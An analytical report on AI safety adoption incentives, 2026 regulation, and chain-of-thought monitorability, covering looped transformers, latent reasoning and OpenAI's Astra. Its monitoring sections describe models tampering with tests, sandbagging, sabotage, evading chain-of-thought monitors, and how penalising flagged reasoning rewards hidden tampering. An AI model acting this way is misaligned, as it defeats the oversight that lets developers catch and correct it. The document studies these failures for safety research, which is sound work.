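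Developers can use the method without restarting training. Adding the documents only in an extra stage covering the last 1% of training took about a tenth as many artificial tokens as including them throughout, and the post-trained model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%.

The extra computation is small. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so 1% more text adds about 200 GPU-hours, not counting the work of generating the documents. The loss of capability is a more serious concern. Average scores on seven tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points from 49%, which Tice and colleagues consider minimal. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout training. In the late-stage version, the score on MMLU fell from 53% to 47%.

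The team had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of these losses may be due to chance. Still, the best architectural change in Tencent's experiments gained just 0.9 points on a different set of tests. Developers who work hard for gains that small may not accept a three-point loss for a safety method.

The safety benefit is also less certain than it looks in the table. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well as an agent with tools, and models of this size can't do the more realistic tests. The models' post-training also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what the team's theory would suggest. Tice and colleagues suggest that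 familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

### A method that needs a different system

Watts and Sokol's proposal to keep dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a model would burden developers more. They would have to choose the design before pretraining, because the separation is harder to add to a finished model than extra documents are. They would also need new training code, a way to sort text into the right parts, and tests at full size, since MiniMax found that an architecture can pass its tests when small and fail when large. Virologists and security engineers might find the public version less useful without those parts.

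In return, the design could protect people from misuse of an open-weight model, but most of those people aren't the developer's customers. The developer would pay nearly all the costs and get only a small part of the benefit. Proposals to keep models' reasoning readable have a similar problem if they rule out a more efficient architecture. Alignment pretraining, by contrast, costs little and might also make a product more reliable.

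Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are easy to add and reduce capability only slightly. They didn't study adoption, but their argument fits OpenAI's changes to Astra's pretraining data.

### Two developers and a shared benefit

A simple game shows why a worthwhile safety method can go unused. Two competing developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt the method. Each adoption costs the adopter 3 and makes accidents less likely, which is worth 2 to each developer because an accident at either company would damage trust in both. The table shows each developer's net payoff.

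| | B adopts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A abstains** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both adopt, each gains 2 from its own adoption and 2 from the other's, and loses 3, for a total of 1. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by abstaining. If B abstains, A gets −1 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. A is better off abstaining in both cases, and so is B, so both abstain and get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

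Now suppose that adoption also brings the adopter a private benefit $b$, which the rival doesn't share. Adopting changes the developer's own result by

$$2 + b - 3 = b - 1$$

A developer therefore does better by adopting whenever $b$ is more than 1, whether or not its rival adopts. If $b$ is 1.5 and B adopts, A gets 2.5 by adopting and 2 by abstaining. If B abstains, A gets 0.5 by adopting and 0 by abstaining.

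The private benefit can come from customers who prefer a safer product, or from avoiding a lawsuit or a fine. The effect of a fine also depends on the chance of being caught. If a developer that doesn't use the method has a 10% chance of being fined, the fine must be more than 10 to have the same effect as a certain loss of more than 1.

With more developers, each gains more if all of them adopt, but no single developer has a stronger incentive to do so. If ten developers adopt, each gets 20 − 3 = 17, but any one of them would get 18 by abstaining while the other nine adopted.

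### Does a bigger danger make developers more careful?

The finance researcher David Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers won't hold back, however terrible an accident could be, in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit all the competitors.

In a simplified version of his argument, being first is worth $V_1$ and being second is worth $V_2$. Whoever deploys first, there is a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that costs each competitor $D$. The advantage of going first is

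$$(V_1 - pD) - (V_2 - pD) = V_1 - V_2$$

The catastrophe cancels out of the decision, so making it ten times worse has no effect. Tan calls the conditions under which companies deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". He proposes two remedies, the first of which is private liability, which would make the developer that causes the harm pay for it. In his two-player model, the liability has to reach $2D$, the total cost to both players. The second is sharing the winner's prize, which would reduce the difference between $V_1$ and $V_2$.

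The cancellation depends on the rival deploying something equally dangerous at once. If waiting gives researchers time to reduce the probability of catastrophe from $p$ to $q$, the advantage of going first becomes

$$V_1 - V_2 - (p-q)D$$

Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and a catastrophe is a loss of 2,000. A delay that reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth 20, so the developer should wait even if it finishes second. The main disagreement is therefore about how much a delay reduces risk, and Tan's model can't settle that.

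Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game, in which each developer wants to be careful as long as the other is. He replies that their model describes the decision before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way.

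The difference affects what an audit can achieve. Suppose a safety method costs 3 for each developer that adopts it, and is worth 4 to each if both adopt it and nothing otherwise. Each then gains 1 if both adopt, loses 3 by adopting alone, and gets nothing by abstaining. Reliable proof that B has adopted is enough to persuade A to do the same. In the original game, A would still rather abstain even with that proof.

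### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that customers don't care whether a developer adopts safety methods. Some do, at least when safety makes the product more useful. A business that gives an agent access to its email has good reason to want an agent that won't misuse that access. But customers can reward only what they can observe, and few can tell a good monitor from a bad one. They notice refusals much more easily, which gives developers a reason to prefer safety methods that rarely interrupt users.

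It also assumes that the benefits of safety divide equally. If the adopter received 3.2 of the total benefit of 4 and its rival 0.8, adopting would be worthwhile even without incentives from customers or the law. Internal agents seem closer to this case. The Hugging Face incident also affected OpenAI's own research systems and prompted questions from regulators, so OpenAI had strong private reasons to extend its monitoring, which may be why it did so within weeks. Harm from a downloaded open-weight model falls much more on people other than the developer.

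Costs can also fall with practice, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers. In the game, if each new version of a method cost a fifth less than the last, two rounds of improvement would reduce the cost from 3 to 1.92. That is below 2, so each developer would adopt the method out of self-interest. But it is hard to get anyone to fund the early versions, because rivals can wait and copy the result. Anthropic published its classifier research, so other companies can use what it learned without funding the failed attempts.

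### Promises made and changed

In 2026, promises, laws and political pressure pushed companies partly toward safety methods and partly away from them. Some of the measures below require a particular method, while others require an outcome, a disclosure or an audit.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Method: stopping development | Weaker since February |
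| Embedded evaluators | Audit | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI signed agreements in November |
| White House accord | Audit and internal controls, plus one outcome | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Outside testing, monitoring and incident reports | Enforceable since 2 August |
| EU Code of Practice | A way to meet the Act's duties | Voluntary; companies may comply in other ways |
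| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure and audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the game's terms, the original pledge was a promise to adopt alone and accept a loss of 1. A company with a large lead loses less by pausing, so the new policy keeps the promise mainly for cases where the loss is small.

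In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Yet METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A developer in the game would act the same way, because it wants everyone to slow down but gains from its own speed. A company that called for a slowdown mainly for publicity would also act this way, so we can't tell from this evidence which explanation is right.

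#### Embedded evaluators

A company gives up much less by letting outsiders inspect it than by pausing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their published risk analysis.

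METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate assessment begun before this arrangement, shows how much can depend on the right to withhold information. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material each one covers.

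OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. A company can weaken a voluntary commitment in this way between the announcement and the contract, and nobody can fine it for doing so.

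Evaluators also need money and people willing to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, reports that it is unclear who will fund evaluators and how much access they will get. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason, auditors will find less if staff are afraid to speak to them.

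#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment specifies an outcome, but the accord has no penalty for a company that fails to meet it.

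Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord doesn't specify how to test a model. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply. Much of the accord was also still a plan in early December. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aimed to hold a first board review by then.

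The accord could still help where developers would adopt a method if they knew their rivals had. It could also be a step towards a law, since its text says governments may later make these measures compulsory.

### What the laws require

#### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger tools. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said it can also order a recall in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The largest fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, and many safety methods would look inexpensive by comparison.

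The duties require developers of very capable models to monitor them once they are on the market, report serious incidents and have outside experts test the models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show how it complies, or meet the same duties in another way. Companies are therefore free to replace one monitor with a better one.

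So far, the AI Office, which supervises these rules, has enforced them mainly by asking questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to report works best together with a duty to monitor.

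Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during internal tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. If the Act applies only once a model is on the market, the threat of a fine would do little to protect outsiders from experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

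#### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and review it every year. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that every three months they must send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24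 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The internal-use requirement matters because the July incident started inside the company.

Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If proper monitoring cost such a company $20 million a year, the fine alone wouldn't be a sufficient financial reason to pay for it, even if the state were certain to catch the violation. The violation would also usually be a failure to disclose or report, rather than a failure to monitor well.

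Disclosure can still create a private benefit if customers, investors or insurers respond to what they learn. Published frameworks allow this, though they show what a company plans to do, not how well it does it. Incident reports are less helpful because New York exempts them from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more fully, but customers then can't use the reports to avoid developers with bad records.

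#### Pressure against stricter rules

American developers also have reason to expect that some rules will weaken or disappear. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. A company that expects a law to be struck down has less reason to spend money complying early.

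Industry groups object mainly to the cost of following different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The complaint is more convincing for small companies, because the fixed costs of compliance are a greater burden for them, though the thresholds in the New York law already exempt most of them from its heaviest duties.

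The politics began to change with the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also report that a group of business leaders has called for rules on AI liability, the remedy that Tan's model supports. The bill and the liability rules were both still proposals in December.

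### Should the law name the method?

The game gives a simple argument for requiring a particular method. If the law makes both developers adopt it, each gets 1 instead of 0, and neither has to fear that the other will save money by skipping it. A method is also easier to inspect than a result. An official can check whether a monitor covers every agent with access to tools, but can't easily check whether the chance of a disaster has fallen from 2% to 1%.

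Punishing developers after a bad outcome works poorly when the outcome is rare or enormous. A developer may not be able to pay for the damage, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to order payment. Tan accepts this limit on liability but argues that the threat of it could still deter developers beforehand. Rules that punish outcomes are better suited to harms that people can recognise when they happen. Since 2 December, for example, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, whichever filter the developer uses. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

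A common requirement can also make a method cheaper. If every large developer has to monitor its agents, suppliers can sell the same monitor to all of them and spread the development cost across more customers.

The main argument against naming a method is that the rule may keep a worse one in use. Suppose the law fines any developer 1.5 for not using a method that costs 3, and researchers then invent another that provides the same safety for 2. Without the rule, a developer would lose 1 with the old method and break even with the new one. Under the rule, it still loses 1 with the old method but loses 1.5 with the new one because of the fine. It therefore keeps the more expensive method until the law changes.

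A law that requires a specific safety method can quickly become outdated. In early 2025, the best published classifier system was Anthropic's, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers. A law requiring that design would have been out of date within about a year, because Anthropic replaced it with a much cheaper one. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind the failed bill, made a related point about a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

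A developer can also comply with a rule about methods without becoming much safer. OpenAI received warnings before the Hugging Face breach but didn't recognise their importance. A law that only required companies to run a monitor would not have addressed that failure. A mandate for alignment pretraining would currently be based on multiple-choice tests of small models, and the researchers can't fully explain how the effect changes during training.

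Regulators could reduce these problems by specifying what a safety method must do and having outsiders check that it does. For instance, a rule could require a developer to monitor all agents with access to tools, detect a set share of planted attacks, and stop a dangerous agent within a fixed time. The developer could switch to any cheaper monitor that passed the same test. This approach suits monitoring better than alignment pretraining, because an auditor can plant an attack and time the response but has no equally direct way to check what a model has learned to value.

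## Can readable reasoning survive a change of architecture?

Requiring developers to monitor their agents only helps if the monitor has something informative to examine. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the model's chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a relevant behaviour from what a model exposes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same week, journalists reported that Astra's architecture needs less written reasoning.

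### An accidental safety tool

Models began to write out their reasoning because it made them better at hard problems. If a problem takes more steps than a transformer's layers allow, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back, and continue from there. Researchers found in 2021 and 2022 that prompting models to do this improved their results, and developers later trained reasoning models to do it at length. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, this was "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety, because the written reasoning is mostly in English.

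A model's written reasoning can also be surprisingly candid. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a scoring program. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explained this candor in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Training a chatbot to look helpful and harmless affects everything it writes, but when developers train a reasoning model on tasks with checkable results, they reward only the final answer. The reasoning affects the reward only through that answer, so the model has no direct incentive to leave out an incriminating thought.

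### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model that needs to write out its reasoning from one that only tends to. Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass its tests. Deleting the tests takes little thought, so if the agent writes that it will delete them, it writes this out of habit, and a later model might delete them without writing anything first. Sabotaging a project over several days while avoiding detection would probably take a lot of planning. If the model can't do that much planning within its layers, it has to do some of it in text.

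The reason is that information moves in one direction during a pass, from the early layers to the late ones. It can get back to an early layer only through a token that the model has written. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can therefore do at most

$$L \times (T+1)$$

layers of processing in a row. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing in a model with 100. By this formula, the model would have to write at least nine tokens along the way.

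This argument guarantees less than it might seem to, because nine tokens could be a short, innocent phrase. Some of the information the model uses must appear in the text, but the incriminating part could stay in the vectors. A model could also give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect chains of thought to stay readable by default because models learn to write from human text. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

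### Training against a monitor

Developers might be tempted to punish a model for bad thoughts. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when a program passes its tests. An honest repair succeeds 40% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the chain and takes away 1 point whenever the chain mentions tampering. The average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
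|---|---|---|
| Tries an honest repair | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, tampering gets the same reward whether or not the model writes about it, so training doesn't favour leaving it out. Adding the penalty means the model gets the most reward when it tampers without writing about it. The developer would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the model had improved.

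A monitor that only alerts staff mostly avoids this problem. But if staff use the alerts to find and repair exploitable tests, the exploits left after many training runs may be the ones the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues list other indirect pressures. The same parameters produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can also change the chain. A penalty for long chains may lead the model to skip steps a monitor needs. Even without such pressures, earlier experiments showed that models trained only on results can drift away from legible English.

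Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably train a model's chain of thought if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly less monitorable.

### How a looped transformer works

An architecture can reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning, even without this pressure from training. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Suppose a model has 20 layers and runs them 4 times. After layer 20, each token's vector goes back to layer 1, and the model chooses the next token only after the fourth pass. The model has the depth of 80 layers but stores the parameters of only 20. If each layer has 500 million parameters of 2 bytes each, the layers take up 20 GB of memory instead of 80 GB.

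Looping saves little else. Raschka explains that each pass produces different vectors and therefore different keys and values, so a looped model needs about as much computation and as large a KV cache as a model with 80 separate layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse. They also found that more passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro uses more passes, running 48 layers four times for a depth of 192.

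Results also depend on the model's size. Raschka describes experiments with Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design in which a small router decides how many passes each token gets. The ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, but the looped design matched it in larger models and often did better, especially with small training budgets.

Monitoring depends on how much processing a model does between one readable token and the next. In the example, the model makes four passes before it produces any words, and each pass after the first starts from the vectors the previous one produced. A monitor that reads text misses all three handovers.

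Deeper processing can also leave less text to read. If we ignore the extra compute that attention needs for longer texts, 80,000 layer steps are enough to produce 4,000 tokens when a model runs its 20 layers once per token, but only 1,000 when it runs them four times. Astral Codex Ten points out that this trade-off gives developers a reason not to loop without limit. But if a model does loop four times, a monitor may get only a quarter as much text.

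### Reasoning entirely in vectors

Fully latent reasoning does without written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested two such designs. Where an ordinary model would choose a token, these models feed the last layer's vector back in as the next input. After several such steps, they return to ordinary tokens to give an answer.

A vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, though a model won't use all of them. Latent reasoning appeals to developers partly because it removes the limit imposed by tokens.

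The table compares the designs, assuming 50 latent steps in the last case.

| Design | Layers stored | Depth between readable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, run once | 20 | 20 |
| 80 layers, run once | 80 | 80 |
| 20 layers, run 4 times | 20 | 80 |
| 20 layers with latent reasoning | 20 | About 1,000 |

A looped transformer with a fixed number of passes still has to write out intermediate reasoning when a problem needs more sequential steps than those passes allow. A latent-reasoning model can add the steps internally, so a person reading its output sees only the answer.

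### Detecting a behaviour from internal states

Some monitoring may be possible without the text. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether monitors could still tell when a model had relied on a hint. They asked models questions with a user remark that suggested the correct answer, then asked the same questions without the remark. They counted a model as having relied on the hint if the remark changed its answer to the suggested one.

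For example, one question asks how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. A model that answers 50 without the hint and 60 with it relied on the hint, while a model that answers 60 both times didn't. The monitor is given only the version with the hint, where both models answer 60, so the answer alone doesn't show which model relied on the hint.

The team compared versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On mathematics problems without hints, the version with written reasoning got 62% right, the two latent versions got about 56%, and a version that answered immediately got 26%. Latent reasoning therefore gave most of the benefit of a chain of thought without any readable text.

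Monitors that read written reasoning did well in mathematics, because the steps often failed to lead to the hinted answer. They were less useful for common-sense questions, where many reasons can support the same choice. The most consistent monitor was a probe that read the model's activations as it produced the answer, and it worked for both written and latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of the reasoning.

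This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and covered a single behaviour. The researchers had to train the models to follow hints. Before that training, the latent models' accuracy in mathematics fell to about 30% when the user suggested the correct answer. The probe needed labelled examples of hint reliance, and for common-sense questions, the monitors did worse on a dataset they hadn't been trained on.

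### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI tested Astra by giving a second model, the monitor, the record of a task and asking it what Astra had done. In some versions OpenAI gave the monitor only the chain of thought, in others only the actions, and in others everything. It scored the monitors with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases they catch by the share of innocent cases they clear. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

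Monitors scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths when they could see only the chain. They also mostly scored lower when they could see everything, but they scored higher when they could see only the actions. Reading the chain still helped a lot with Astra, though less than it did with Sol.

OpenAI attributes most of the fall to shorter chains. At the same medium reasoning setting, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in others. For instance, when a health question included the patient's opinion, that opinion could shift Astra's answer even though the chain gave reasons that seemed independent of it.

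Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long people need for the competition mathematics problems that each model solves half the time when it must answer immediately. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure could be too high if similar problems were in the training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, gives a likely value of 15 to 40 minutes and a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is more than twice AISI's estimate for Sol.

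OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep other things out of its chain of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. According to AISI, people can still generally understand Astra's reasoning, but it is more compressed and contains more phrases with unclear meanings.

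When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, especially against monitors that saw only its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all the sabotage in several tests. They were bad at recognising deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI says it probably couldn't catch reliably. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside ordinary text, so tasks that take a lot of written reasoning should remain easier to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether the tests justify that conclusion. Failing to find an ability in a few tests is weaker evidence than finding one.

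OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI hasn't stated the limit, so outsiders can't hold the company to this.

### What journalists reported about Astra's design

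Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. The Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used the method in part of the model.

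OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, they confirmed that the model uses some looping. Hashim reports only that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and that when Hashim asked OpenAI for details, it just referred him to Pachocki's post. Davies and Bearman, whose account includes disclosures up to mid-October, write that OpenAI hadn't categorically confirmed the design.

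| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is less monitorable than Sol | OpenAI's tests | Confirmed |
| Astra solves more without written reasoning | Tests by OpenAI and AISI | Confirmed |
| Part of Astra is a looped transformer | The Information's anonymous source | Not categorically confirmed |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement | Stated without supporting figures |
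| The new architecture made Astra harder to monitor | Critics' inference | Disputed |

### The argument over depth

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

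The red line was never very precise. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers only to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and to document the decision if they released the model. Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote that paper. OpenAI published detailed results on monitorability, as the paper also recommended, but Astra's system card doesn't name the model's architecture.

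Pachocki's defence is that total depth matters more than how a developer achieves it. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. Each vector goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a depth of eight. The looped model hides no more from a monitor than an ordinary eight-layer model would, and nobody objected when developers built ordinary models with more layers. The argument is sound for a limited loop, which is why such a loop is much less worrying than fully latent reasoning.

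But outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. Raschka adds that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more layers and no loop. He still thinks Astra is highly likely to use looping, but he attributes its success mainly to better training methods and data.

Depth is also only a rough guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If Pachocki is right, Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023, yet AISI's estimate for Astra is almost nine times its estimate for Sol. A model can probably learn to do much more with a similar number of layers. For example, Watts and Sokol suggest that developers may train a large model on answers that originally took long reasoning, and the model may learn to produce similar answers directly.

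OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning while the architecture stayed the same, which is good evidence that training contributed. But this control differs from the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, which a looped design would be most likely to improve. OpenAI found that the two increased together and was still investigating why. A convincing test would be to train looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the same data and compare their monitorability.

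Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its method and extending it until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. This concern is more persuasive than the claim that Astra's own loop is dangerous. Even if no generation is more than twice as deep as the last, models could be eight times as deep after three generations, and a developer could describe every step as modest.

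Monitoring may also become harder even without more looping. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong post, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring probably won't get easier, and argues that OpenAI has no promising backup. Pachocki expects monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's safety overview calls for better ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

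### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its own models, particularly the most powerful ones, in its Mythos class. It reported that Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Mythos Preview under the most effective prompt. In its tests, Anthropic also regularly finds some reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, although its more powerful models have been improving on this measure.

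Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". It also said that the model's chain of thought was legible and informative, and that the model didn't obscure it spontaneously. For chains of the same length, it found that the model had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so not every new model shows an increase as large as Astra's.

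All three companies report some difficulty with monitoring, but the claims about looping concern only OpenAI's model. This suggests that training and growing ability can make models harder to monitor without a new architecture, but doesn't prove it, because the other two companies' designs aren't public either. The looped models that outsiders can inspect, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ouro, are small. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model that has been shown to use fully latent reasoning.

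### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman, in a November 2026 update of their work on disclosure, list five conditions that must hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to be useful, and propose something developers should disclose for each. They compared the public disclosures of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with this list and gave all three the same ratings.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to disclose | Current disclosure |
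|---|---|---|---|
| The chain exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning moves into vectors | Outside access to raw chains and relevant details of the architecture | Partial |
| People can read the chain | Language turns into private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
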